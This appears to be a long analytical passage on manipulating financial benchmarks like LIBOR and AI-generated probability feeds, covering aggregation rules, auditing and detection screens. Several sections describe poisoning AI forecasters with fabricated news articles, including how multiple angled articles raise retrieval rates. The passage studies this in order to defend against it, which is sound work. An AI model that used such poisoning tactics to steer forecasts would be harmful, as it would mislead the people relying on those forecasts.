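Barclays did not require its submitters to record how they reached their figures. An AI feed can store the question, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version, the output of every run and each step of the arithmetic. With a complete log, an auditor could recompute the average, the correction and the published value exactly, and so expose an edited number or an unexplained override. The auditor would have to run the model again to check its answers.

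Re-running a forecast requires the same evidence, but the web changes. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, acknowledged in *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* that search results shift and that later information can leak into such tests. FutureSearch deals with this by searching a frozen copy of the web. Its tool runs a live search, removes every page it has not archived, and has a language model write new summaries of the rest. That works well for comparing forecasters, but an auditor would want the exact documents and summaries the feed used for the original forecast.

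Even with identical documents, the answers will vary. The feed that averages five runs, for example, has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An auditor could estimate the true average to within about a point by re-running the question 100 times, but an honest published number will often be three or four points away from that average, so a four-point gap on one day would not prove tampering. If the operator added four points every day for a month, and the daily errors were independent, the average gap would have a standard deviation of only 2.7 ÷ √30, or 0.5 points, so chance could not explain an average gap of about four points. Re-running is therefore better at catching a borrower who steadily pushes the number down than a trader who distorts it once at a fixing.

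An operator that runs a model on its own machines can make the runs repeatable, though the model will run more slowly. An operator that rents a model usually cannot do this, and the supplier may withdraw the model. An auditor examining a dispute over a five-year contract would probably have to use a newer model, whose training data may include what happened. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, cites a study of AI trading agents in which the best agents lost at least half their apparent performance because the models had been reciting memorized history. If the published forecast was 0.70 and a newer model gives 0.95, the auditor might wrongly accuse the operator of pushing the number down.

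To check for such knowledge, FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 on the results of five events from May 2026, the model's last month of training, and it got none right. The company found no sign that the model had been trained on the answers to its forecasting questions, but noted that more recent training could still help the model target its research. Asking a model where its knowledge ends is unreliable. When FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three models whose developers had not published them, it found that two of the models gave dates that were months off.

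The log is also only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. An operator can address this by sending an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that will no longer match if anyone later alters the file. The fingerprint cannot reveal runs the operator never recorded. To find those, an auditor would need the model supplier's usage records.

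## How the aggregation rule changes the cost of manipulation

An administrator can make manipulation less profitable by changing the formula that combines a benchmark's inputs. Limiting the influence of any single input makes the result more expensive to manipulate, but it also discards honest information that would make the result more accurate. In the extreme case, a formula that ignored every input would prevent manipulation but produce a useless benchmark, because the result would contain none of the inputs' information.

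### Weighting trades by size

Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, and Piotr Dworczak studied this conflict for benchmarks calculated from trades and summarized their model in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust*. In the model, the administrator sees the price and size of each trade but not who made it, and each price is a noisy measure of the asset's fair value. Some traders hold contracts that gain when the benchmark moves, and only they know how much they stand to gain. They can distort the benchmark by trading at an artificial price, which costs them money because they buy too high or sell too low. The administrator cannot fine anyone, but it chooses how much weight to give trades of each size, aiming to minimize the benchmark's average squared error once the manipulators have responded.

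The solution gives the smallest trades almost no weight because distorting their prices costs so little. Oil traders reportedly exploited this weakness in the prices published by Platts, a price-reporting company. They offered a small amount at a loss to push the published price down, then bought shiploads at the lower price. The weight rises with trade size and then levels off, so a trader with a large exposure cannot dominate the benchmark with one very large trade.

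The volume-weighted average price, a common alternative, weights each trade in proportion to its size, however large the trade. Duffie and Dworczak proved that it is the only rule of this type that resists a certain form of collusion among traders. If every trade above £50 million had the same weight, a trader with £100 million to sell could double its influence by splitting the order into two trades. If small trades had almost no weight, several small traders could gain influence by pooling their orders. Regrouping the same volume into different trades does not change a volume-weighted average, so this rule is safer where traders can easily split or pool their orders.

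Duffie and Dworczak also found that an administrator should tolerate some manipulation. For example, an administrator might have ten trades, five small and five large, whose prices differ from fair value by independent errors with a standard deviation of one basis point. One small trade belongs to a manipulator, who distorts its price by 20 basis points times the trade's weight, in a direction the administrator cannot predict.

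| Weight on each small trade | Weight on each large trade | Distortion of the manipulator's trade (basis points) | Resulting shift in the benchmark (basis points) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.119 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.140 |

Ignoring the small trades eliminates the manipulation but discards half the data. A weight of 0.07 cuts the expected squared error by about 40 percent, even with manipulation. Reducing the weight from 0.10 to 0.07 halves the manipulator's effect, because the manipulator distorts the price less when they have less influence, and the distortion also gets less weight.

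An AI feed that reads several market prices could weight each one by the money available in its market. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, by Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, studied this weighting for automated market makers, which are programs that trade cryptocurrencies at a price set by a formula. It made a weighted median as expensive as possible to move, and did the same for a weighted mean if the shift was small. For small shifts, the mean cost up to about twice as much to move as the median, because the cheapest attack on the mean moves every market, while an attack on the median needs to move only half the weight. The mean was more vulnerable to large shifts. Once a manipulator has tripled the price in one market, each further push there costs less, so attacking a single market can be cheaper than attacking them all.

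### Mean, median and trimmed mean

In *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, Hernando-Veciana (2025) traced the choice between these rules to the manipulator's costs. In his model, changing one input by an amount q costs

c(q) + f

The variable cost c(q) rises faster as the change grows, like the cost of pushing a market price. The manipulator also pays a fixed cost f for each input changed, however large the change, such as the transaction fee on a blockchain.

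He judged a rule by the least a manipulator must spend to move the benchmark to a given target. This standard fits contracts that trigger at a threshold. A trader on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency lending platform, used $10 million to inflate the published price of a token, then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against it.

The mean makes manipulation most expensive when there is no fixed cost, and the median does when there is no variable cost. Suppose ten inputs are all at 0.30 and a manipulator wants the benchmark at 0.40. The table compares a variable cost of $100,000 × q² with a fixed cost of $100 per input. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest inputs.

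| Rule | Cheapest attack with variable cost only | Cheapest attack with fixed cost only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Raise all ten by 0.10: $10,000 | Raise two by 0.50: $200 |
| Trimmed mean | Raise eight by 0.10: $8,000 | Raise three by 0.60: $300 |
| Median | Raise six by 0.10: $6,000 | Raise five by 0.20: $500 |

The proof compares only symmetric rules, which return the center whenever the inputs are spread evenly around it, as the mean, median and trimmed mean do. If the cheapest attack on a rule leaves the inputs spread evenly around the manipulator's target, every symmetric rule returns that target under the same attack, so none costs more to manipulate than that rule.

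When manipulation has only a variable cost, the cheapest way to move the mean is to raise every input by the same amount, because a few large changes cost more than many small ones. This shifts the inputs without changing the shape of their distribution, so the mean is the best rule. When there is only a fixed cost, someone manipulating a median only has to move enough inputs from below the target to above it. Where those inputs land does not affect the cost, so the manipulator can place them to leave an even spread around the target, which makes the median the best rule.

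When both costs matter, Hernando-Veciana solved a case in which all the honest inputs are equal. If the variable cost grows with the square of the change, his formula for the share of inputs to drop at each end simplifies to

½ × (f − c) ÷ (f + c)

where c is the variable cost of moving one input by twice the target shift. If the fixed cost is three times as large as c, the administrator should drop a quarter of the inputs at each end, as LIBOR did. If the fixed cost is no larger than c, the plain mean beats every trimmed mean.

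Some inputs may cost more to manipulate than others. If the cost grows with how far an input is moved, the best rule is a weighted mean that gives more weight to the inputs that cost more to move. If the cost of corrupting each input is fixed, the ordinary median is still best, even if one input costs ten times as much to corrupt as another.

### Ten runs of one feed

Most of the cost of poisoning an AI feed's inputs is fixed, because a fabricated article costs about the same whatever its content. This favors the median as the aggregation rule. Suppose an operator runs its system ten times, every unaffected run gives 0.30, and each run that relies on a fabricated article gives 0.90. If three runs rely on one, the mean rises to 0.48 but the median stays at 0.30.

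| Runs moved to 0.90 | Mean | Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

On a contract that pays $1 million times the published probability, an attacker who moves three runs earns $180,000 under the mean and nothing under the median. An attacker who moves six earns $360,000 under the mean and $600,000 under the median. The median protects the feed only while an attacker controls fewer than half the runs. An attacker who controls more than half earns more under the median than under the mean.

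Real runs differ from one another, so the median moves a little even when few of them are corrupted. Suppose the honest runs are 0.20, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, with a mean and median of 0.30. If an attacker raises the three lowest to 0.90, the median rises to 0.35 and the mean to 0.50.

The LIBOR records show the same pattern. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) took banks' actual submissions from January 2005 to June 2012 and replaced the lowest one, two or three each day with that day's highest submission. Three colluding banks would have moved three-month dollar LIBOR by 1.50 basis points on average under the trimmed mean and by 1.14 under a median. For Euribor, whose panel had 43 banks in 2012, the figures were 0.54 and 0.27. But for Australian dollar LIBOR, where only seven or eight banks submitted rates, three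 colluders would have moved the median further than they would have moved the result of any other rule tested.

Disagreement among the banks also made manipulation easier. The effect of three colluders on dollar LIBOR rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 afterwards, as the submissions spread out during the financial crisis. A feed's median would likewise give less protection on questions where its honest runs disagree more.

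Using the median seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all when nobody is attacking. In tests reported in *AIA Forecaster*, the median and the trimmed mean of ten forecasts performed about as well as the simple average. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) lists the geometric mean and averages of log-odds among the other pooling methods that researchers have compared. Averaging the log-odds would be a poor choice against fabricated news. With three of the ten runs at 0.90 and the rest at 0.30, it gives 0.52, higher than the plain mean of 0.48.

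Adjustments made after averaging can magnify an attack. The AIA Forecaster corrects for excessive caution by multiplying the log-odds of its combined forecast by √3, which pushes the forecast toward 0 or 1. This improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But with this correction, an attack that raises the mean 18 points, from 0.30 to 0.48, raises the published number 28 points, from 0.19 to 0.47. If the operator had used the median, the same three corrupted runs would have left the published number at 0.19.

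### Runs that read the same article

How many inputs to drop depends on how many an attacker can corrupt. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) analyzes a panel in which some members report honestly and up to m lie, knowing what everyone else will report. If each member can report only "high" or "low", and the liars' share is small enough, the best rule for minimizing absolute error is to drop the m highest and m lowest reports and average the rest. The best rule for squared error is slightly different.

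In Guo and Kong's analysis, the damage depends on the share of liars, not their number, so an operator that goes from ten runs to a hundred gains no protection if the same fraction of runs reads the false article. They also found that even a small group of liars could do serious harm when the range of possible reports was wider.

An attacker's chance of corrupting a majority of runs depends on whether the runs search separately. Suppose each of ten runs has a 30 percent chance of reading a false article. If the runs are independent, six or more will read it about 5 percent of the time. If they all receive the same search results, all ten will read it 30 percent of the time, and no averaging rule can help.

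Agents that search separately can still find the same article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA system and measured how often a fabricated article changed a stock forecast's direction or whether the forecast was large enough to act on. The article did so for 60 percent of forecasts from a simple forecaster, 39 percent of those from a single AIA agent and 34 percent of the system's final forecasts. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading more, which made the false article one of about 22 passages instead of one of five, while averaging the ten agents added little.

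The attacker can also make a search more likely to find the story. Putting eight versions of one article in the archive instead of one raised a simple forecaster's chance of retrieving at least one of them only from 21 to 28 percent, because the copies competed with one another. Four articles reporting the same invented event from different angles, such as company earnings and the wider economy, raised it from 25 to 59 percent. The share of opposing forecasts that were reversed rose from 26 to 42 percent, but the test had too few questions to rule out chance.

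These results show that an AI feed differs from Hernando-Veciana's model, in which the manipulator pays for each input changed. With an AI feed, the manipulator pays for each article, and one article may change all ten runs. Moving a majority of the runs could then cost no more than moving one, and the median would lose its advantage. Partitioned retrieval gives each run its own share of the archive, so the manipulator needs a separate article for each run and the cost again rises with the number of runs changed. Even then, the manipulator can move the median by planting articles in most of the partitions, just as Lu and Zhang defeated a median of single-document forecasts once most of the documents were false.

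### A panel of separate feeds

An administrator could instead publish the median of several companies' feeds. A median of three feeds resists direct tampering with one of them. To move the median far, a manipulator would have to corrupt a second company or find a weakness that two of the companies share.

A panel also reduces the effect of each operator's own interest on the benchmark. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), in *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, modeled a benchmark that averages trades by several banks, each with its own exposure. In the model, doubling the number of banks while halving each bank's trades keeps the amount of data the same but halves the expected squared error from manipulation, because some banks want the rate higher and others want it lower, so their distortions partly cancel. This would not happen if all the operators wanted to move the benchmark in the same direction,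 as banks did when they lowered their submissions to look healthy.

Separate ownership does not make forecasts independent. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the Covid-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined from many modeling teams. The combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34 percent, far less than it could have if the teams' errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions. At a correlation of 0.78, five feeds are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

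The correlations between companies' models overstate how much the models have in common. If two forecasters each give a 10 percent chance to an event that then happens, they make the same error even if they reasoned separately from different evidence. The same news may have surprised them both.

How well a panel resists manipulation depends on whether the same attack moves all its members. On market questions, Zhang and Stadie found models from four companies about equally easy to mislead once they had read a false article. A panel of feeds built on those models would therefore resist manipulation mainly by making it less likely that most members read the article. Feeds that draw on different news archives would do this better than feeds that use the same search engine.

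Including a less accurate forecaster may be worthwhile if it uses different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger one that duplicates the others. Studies of combined forecasts should therefore report how much evidence the forecasters share, and a panel's administrator could ask its members for the same information.

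### Making honest reports pay

The rules described so far limit the effect of dishonest inputs. Coulter and colleagues designed a scheme that would also make dishonesty expensive. The administrator calculates LIBOR from the banks' actual trades, then asks each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others. The administrator next draws a random threshold rate. If any banks have named a rate at or below the threshold, the administrator picks one of them at random, and that bank must make the loan at the threshold rate.

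A bank does best by reporting the lowest rate at which it would lend. Suppose that rate is 4.90 percent. If it reports 5.00 and the threshold is 4.95, it misses a profitable loan. If it reports 4.80 and the threshold is 4.85, it has to lend at a loss. The bank lends to the administrator, which repays only if the bank named as borrower would have repaid.

The administrator compares each bank's trades with a rate based on the other banks' answers, sometimes combined with their trades, and fines the bank more heavily the further its trades are from that rate. Fines reduce manipulation but do not eliminate it, because the model limits their size. The banks' answers never enter LIBOR, so a bank cannot move the benchmark by lying in its answers. Banks that deal with one another repeatedly could still agree to lie to reduce each other's fines.

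For AI feeds, a bet on the event could replace the loan. An operator would state a probability, and the administrator would draw a random price between $0 and $1 for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. The operator would have to buy the contract if the price was below its stated probability and sell it if the price was above. If all prices are equally likely, stating a probability that differs by d from its real forecast costs the operator d² dollars per contract on average.

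The bet works best if the stated probability does not feed into the benchmark. If it did, an operator with $1 million of exposure would still profit from a small lie. Limiting its most profitable lie to one percentage point would require bets on 50 million contracts at a time. If the statement serves only as a check on the published feed, a much smaller bet makes honesty the most profitable choice.

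The scheme would be harder to run for AI forecasts than for bank loans. A bet on a default within five years might take five years to settle, and an operator could go out of business before then. Fines for straying from the other operators' answers would also discourage operators from publishing an unusual but correct forecast. An operator whose system had read a false article would honestly bet on the wrong probability, so the scheme would not protect against input poisoning that reached most of the panel.

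## How manipulation can be detected

An operator accused of publishing manipulated numbers would probably point to its track record, which would have looked clean in the experiments with fabricated news. Zhang and Stadie tested a forecaster on 183 questions about the direction of share prices. It was right 48 percent of the time without an attack and 52 percent of the time with a fabricated article among its documents, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had chosen each article's direction before anyone knew how the shares would move, and the effect of the attack becomes visible when the questions are split by whether that direction proved right.

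| Article's direction | Questions | Forecaster right, no article | Forecaster right, with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| Proved wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| All | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The overall figure with the article is the average of the two groups:

(96 × 86 + 87 × 15) ÷ 183 ≈ 52

The forecaster's predictions now mostly matched the article, so they were right when the attacker happened to be right. An attacker who guesses the direction of a share price is right about half the time, and the gains and losses cancel. Anyone trading on the forecasts would in effect have been making the same bets as the attacker.

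The forecaster was already no more accurate than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. A feed that is right 70 percent of the time would fall to about 50 percent if it followed a guessing attacker on every question. But a manipulator with one linked contract needs only a few false readings. If the feed followed the attacker on five questions in a thousand, its accuracy would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point.

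### How many outcomes it takes

A single event rarely proves a probability wrong. If the true chance is 0.50 and the feed shows 0.55, the event is only 1.1 times as likely under the feed's number as under the true one. An event that happens after the feed put its chance at 1 percent is more suspicious, but an unmanipulated feed that publishes thousands of forecasts will occasionally have such misses.

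An auditor with many resolved questions can subtract each outcome, coded 0 or 1, from the forecast and average the gaps. For an honest, calibrated feed the average should be close to zero. If the true chance of each event is p, the random error in the average of n independent questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 questions that each have a true probability of 0.50, the standard error of the measured bias is 0.025. A bias of 0.05 is then two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for a finding, but the measured bias would still fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias, the auditor needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which takes roughly 800 questions.

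| True chance of each event | Questions for a 50% chance of detecting a 0.05 bias | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 780 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 260 | 500 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 140 | 280 |

Comparing Brier scores would require four times as many questions, and the auditor would also have to know the honest forecasts. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so a feed with one question per meeting would take almost a century to reach 780 questions.

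Related questions add less information than independent ones. If a feed publishes questions in groups of ten, each about a single election, and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, a group provides about as much information as 1.8 independent questions. The auditor would then need about 4,300 questions instead of 780.

The calculation also assumes that the manipulator pushes every forecast the same way. A manipulator who raises one question in ten by 0.05 creates an average bias of only 0.005, and detecting that takes about 78,000 questions. A manipulator who raises some forecasts and lowers others may leave no average bias.

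### The screens that researchers used on LIBOR

LIBOR submissions could not be checked against a later outcome, so researchers used statistical tests, which economists call screens, to look for patterns that honest submissions would be unlikely to produce. The simplest screen compares a benchmark with related prices. In 2008, for example, the Wall Street Journal compared LIBOR with the cost of insurance against banks' defaults.

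Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, compared LIBOR with the rates that dealers bid for dollar deposits outside the United States. LIBOR measured the rates at which lenders offered money, so it should have been slightly above the bids. Until August 2007, banks' submissions were 6 to 12 basis points above them. LIBOR then fell below the bids and stayed 10 to 40 basis points under them until late summer 2011. The gap began to close after news that UBS was cooperating with antitrust authorities.

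Frozen markets could explain much of this gap. The Financial Services Authority's *Internal Audit report* (2013) on its own handling of LIBOR pointed out that few banks were lending for longer terms, that loans made later in the day could differ from the 11 am rate, and that unusually large or small loans carried different rates. It concluded that these problems would have separated LIBOR from other rates even without manipulation. Youle added that such comparisons are too coarse to detect the shifts of a basis point or less that traders usually asked for.

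On April 16, 2008, the British Bankers' Association brought forward its review of LIBOR, and a spokesman said it could remove banks that misreported. Over the next two days, banks raised their submissions, and dollar LIBOR had its largest jump since August 2007. Borrowing costs may have been rising anyway, but a warning about accuracy should not have changed the submissions of banks that were already reporting accurately.

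Another screen tests whether submissions agree too closely. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) examined one-month dollar LIBOR from January 2007 to May 2008. It found some odd submissions by individual banks but judged the evidence "inconsistent with a material manipulation" of the rate. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) found that the middle eight submissions were almost identical every day from August 2006 to August 2007.

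On August 8, 2006, 14 of the 16 banks submitted 5.370 percent. The next day, 12 banks submitted 5.330, a figure that no bank had used since June. Banks submitted their figures without seeing one another's, so Abrantes-Metz and Metz thought it unlikely that they had converged by watching their rivals. They also doubted that banks of different sizes and risks would have exactly the same borrowing costs. They considered an explicit agreement the most likely explanation, but stressed that a screen cannot prove one.

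Much of the pattern has an innocent explanation. On August 8, 2006, the Federal Reserve stopped raising interest rates after two years of increases, and it held its target rate steady for more than a year. Every bank received the same news between the two submissions, and most rounded their figures to a whole basis point. Youle also describes identical submissions as normal before the crisis, when lenders saw little difference in risk among the banks. The published messages also show no agreement among all 16 banks. Nearly all of Barclays' requests to outside traders concerned Euribor, not dollar LIBOR.

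The screen most closely tied to the traders' motive checks whether submissions cluster at the edge of the trimmed range. *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* (Snider and Youle, 2010) introduced the idea, and Youle later described the test in detail. A bank that wants a low fixing gains nothing by submitting a rate below the fourth-lowest among the other 15 banks, so its submissions should fall at that cutoff or just above it.

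To estimate how much clustering would occur without manipulation, Youle predicted each bank's submission from the whole panel's recent submissions. Between January 2005 and July 2007, the model predicted that 14.1 percent of three-month dollar submissions would fall within the basis point just below the cutoff, but only 6.7 percent did. Most of the missing submissions were just above the cutoff.

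The test also produces false alarms. When dishonest banks move their submissions toward a cutoff that an honest bank happens to set, the honest bank's figures look clustered too. In simulations, the test flagged an honest bank between 10 and 29 percent of the time at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent. The test pools months of submissions, so it cannot identify a suspicious day. Strong clustering does not imply a large distortion. Youle's later model estimated that LIBOR was largely accurate before the crisis, when the clustering was strongest, and about eight basis points too low afterwards.

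### What exposed the banks

Comparisons with market rates helped start the LIBOR investigations, but witnesses had raised the problem earlier. The New York Fed (2012) recounted that contacts, including Barclays staff, had given it signs of inaccurate LIBOR reporting in the fall of 2007 and early 2008. On April 1, 2008, a bank outside the LIBOR panel complained to the FSA that LIBOR was at least 25 to 30 basis points below the rates banks could get in the market. A month later, the FSA told the bank to take the matter to the British Bankers' Association.

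The FSA's auditors later found 74 sets of communications from 2007 to 2009 that mentioned or hinted at low reporting, 26 of which mentioned it directly. The regulator had treated the problem as a symptom of frozen markets. The CFTC, by contrast, responded to press reports that banks were understating their rates by contacting the FSA in late April 2008 and asking banks for information from that autumn. Snider and Youle's paper appeared in 2010, after the investigation had begun.

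Low LIBOR submissions were widely known in the market, but derivatives traders' requests to submitters were not. Auditors reviewed about 97,000 of the Financial Services Authority's (FSA) documents from the period and found no reference to these requests. Investigators learned about them from the banks' own messages. Price data would not have been enough, as one exchange in the FSA's notice to Barclays shows. On Thursday, December 14, 2006, a trader asked for a low three-month dollar rate the following Monday. The submitter passed the request to a colleague, who within seconds set a calendar reminder that read "USD 3mth LIBOR DOWN". On Monday, Barclays lowered its submission by half a basis point, for that day only.

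No screen would have detected such a small change, but the reminder explains it. Regulators relied on messages again when they investigated ISDAfix. Financial Advisor's *CFTC to Investigate Whether Benchmark Was Rigged* reported that investigators were reading a million emails and instant messages, and that electronic communications had been critical in the cases against Barclays and UBS.

An insider at an AI company might leave similar evidence in messages and in the system's change history. An outsider who pays a website to publish a fabricated article need not contact the operator, so the evidence would be in the website's payment records. Investigators would need a reason to request those records, and a screen could provide one.

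### Screens for a probability feed

An auditor can detect manipulation with far fewer questions by comparing a feed with other feeds than by checking it against outcomes. Suppose two honest feeds typically differ by about six percentage points on a question, with neither usually higher. If a manipulator raises one of them by five percentage points on every question, an auditor who compares the feeds needs about 12 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of noticing. An auditor who relies on outcomes needs about 780, because each outcome is either 0 or 1 and so is much noisier than a forecast.

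Comparing a feed with others can reveal manipulation only if the others have not been manipulated too. AI systems from different companies tend to follow the same fabricated article, so agreement among feeds that search the same news is weak evidence that they are sound. A feed that searches a separate archive is a better check. Feeds can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different question wording or better information. An auditor could therefore check whether the gap between feeds widens near a fixing and closes afterwards, like the price reversals around the 4 pm currency fix. Better information would not explain a gap that appears only when contracts settle.

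A low-variation screen could compare repeated runs of one feed. If ten runs usually differ by several percentage points but one day all give the same number, the operator may have replaced the results with its own number, or all the runs may have relied on the same article. The runs may also agree because the event has become nearly certain, so the screen is more informative when the shared number is near 50 percent.

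A sudden move that rests on one document is a more specific warning of input poisoning. An auditor could remove the document and rerun the forecast. If the number returns to its previous level, the move depended on that document. The size of the move can also help identify poisoning. In Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, a fabricated article typically changed the predicted return by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for a genuine article in the same position. In a test on 41 questions, a fabricated article also cut the share of forecasts too small to act on from 68 to 30 percent.

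Real scoops also begin with one document. Suppose that one new article in 50 is fabricated, and that fabricated articles change the forecaster's decision 64 percent of the time and genuine ones 22 percent, as in the stock tests. When a new article changes a decision, the chance that it is fabricated is

(0.02 × 0.64) ÷ (0.02 × 0.64 + 0.98 × 0.22) ≈ 0.06

An administrator that discarded every such article would mostly discard real news. It would do better to have someone call the company before the fixing. An attacker can also publish several reports of the same invented event. Removing any one of them then changes little, so the auditor would have to remove all of them together.

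Another screen compares a feed's errors with the positions of people who hold contracts linked to it. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a study of LIBOR, tested for a similar pattern: whether banks' submissions were skewed in favor of their own exposure. For a feed, the auditor would count an error as positive if it helped the holder and negative if it hurt. If a trader gains from a high number on one question and a low number on another, distortions of +0.05 on the first and −0.05 on the second cancel in an ordinary average, but this method gives an average of 0.05 in the trader's favor.

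An exchange can see who holds the contracts it lists, but a private contract may be known only to its two parties. If the auditor tests many holders and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, it will flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest holders. A trader might also have noticed that a feed overstates the risk of default and bought contracts whose payout depends on the feed. The feed's errors would then match the trader's positions even though the trader had not caused them.

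### Checking the numbers against one another

A feed that covers many related questions can be checked on the day it publishes, because its probabilities must obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a $1 contract on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

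The same method applies to the bank that wants a company's default to look likely. Suppose an honest feed shows a 0.10 chance of default within one year and 0.18 within two. The bank has somebody change the one-year number to 0.30 and leave the two-year number alone. A default within one year is also a default within two, so the one-year chance cannot be higher. If a trader could deal at the feed's numbers, selling the one-year contract for 30 cents and buying the two-year contract for 18 cents would guarantee a profit:

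| What happens | One-year contract sold | Two-year contract bought | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default in the first year | pays out $1.00 | receives $1.00 | $0.12 |
| Default in the second year | pays nothing | receives $1.00 | $1.12 |
| No default | pays nothing | receives nothing | $0.12 |

Nobody can trade at the feed's numbers, so the profit only measures how inconsistent they are. Paleka and colleagues use a stricter version, in which each trade moves the price against the trader. By that measure, the guaranteed profit here is about 2 cents. They count a violation once the profit reaches 1 cent, as it would if two parties' chances added up to 110 percent. They need this tolerance because an honest model might give a candidate 48 percent in one run and 50 percent in the next.

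The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Suppose a feed separately estimates the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it will not. The two estimates should add up to 1. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.60 miss that total by ten percentage points, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the guaranteed profit is about 1 cent for the first pair and 6 cents for the second. This sensitivity is useful for forecasts of rare events such as defaults, where a small change in the probability can be a large proportional change in the risk.

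Paleka and colleagues tested ten consistency rules on language models from 2024. Models that broke the rules more often generally had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.85 in one comparison and 0.49 in another. But when the researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, its forecasts were no more accurate. It followed the rules it had corrected for but did no better on other rules.

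A manipulator can also avoid detection by moving the related numbers together. If the bank's accomplice raises the one-year chance to 0.30 and the two-year chance to 0.37, no guaranteed profit remains. Changing a single number can also go undetected if the change is small enough. Raising the one-year chance from 0.10 to 0.17 keeps it below the two-year figure and adds $70,000 to the payout of a contract that pays $1 million times the one-year probability.

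An auditor can make manipulation harder to hide by asking the system related questions that the feed does not publish, such as the chance that a company will default within 18 months. If an insider raised only the published one-year chance to 0.30, the 18-month answer would stay near its original level, perhaps 0.14. The two figures would conflict, because the chance of default within 18 months cannot be lower than the chance within one year. This check would not expose a fabricated report that the company had missed a bond payment, because the system would probably use the report in all its default forecasts and raise them together.

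## The reforms that followed the benchmark scandals

After the scandals, Britain gave LIBOR a new administrator and made rigging it a specific crime. International regulators agreed on standards for all benchmarks, and the European Union made similar standards compulsory. The messages that exposed the LIBOR traders survived because banks had kept them for other purposes, but EU law now requires the administrator of a major benchmark to record its calls and messages with submitters and to keep enough data for an auditor to repeat each calculation. The financial industry eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual overnight borrowing.

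### A new administrator and a criminal offense

After the fine on Barclays in June 2012, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, who was about to become the first chief executive of the FCA, to review LIBOR. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012) identified a gap in the law. Neither submitting a rate to LIBOR nor administering it was a regulated activity, so the regulator could act against a bank only because LIBOR was connected with other business that it supervised.

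Wheatley recommended that the regulator supervise both the submission of rates to LIBOR and its administration, and approve the individuals who carried them out. The British Bankers' Association would hand LIBOR to a new administrator, chosen by an independent committee through a tender. The new administrator would look for suspicious submissions and write a code of conduct requiring the banks to keep records of their transactions and undergo regular outside audits. ICE Benchmark Administration, part of a group that runs exchanges, eventually took over the role.

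He proposed waiting three months before publishing each bank's figure, to reduce the stigma of a high submission. The delay would probably also hinder collusion, because a trader could no longer check the same day whether an ally at another bank had submitted the promised rate. But it would also delay checks by outsiders. In 2008 it would have kept the Wall Street Journal from comparing banks' latest submissions with the price of insurance against their defaults.

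The government accepted the recommendations in full. The new criminal offense took effect on April 1, 2013, too late to apply to the traders whose fraud convictions the courts have since quashed.

Wheatley decided against replacing LIBOR, saying when HM Treasury released the review that the system was broken but "not beyond repair". So many contracts referred to the rate that he thought a switch would risk financial instability and a wave of lawsuits. Use of LIBOR had not noticeably declined since the scandal.

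Under the reforms, banks would use real transactions to support their LIBOR submissions, and the association would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan lengths with too few trades. In 2012 LIBOR covered ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, or 150 rates. By 2021 only 35 remained. Those rates still had too little lending behind them, which eventually ended LIBOR.

### The IOSCO principles

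Wheatley also led the international response with Gary Gensler, the chairman of the CFTC. They chaired a task force of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) sets out 19 principles in four groups.

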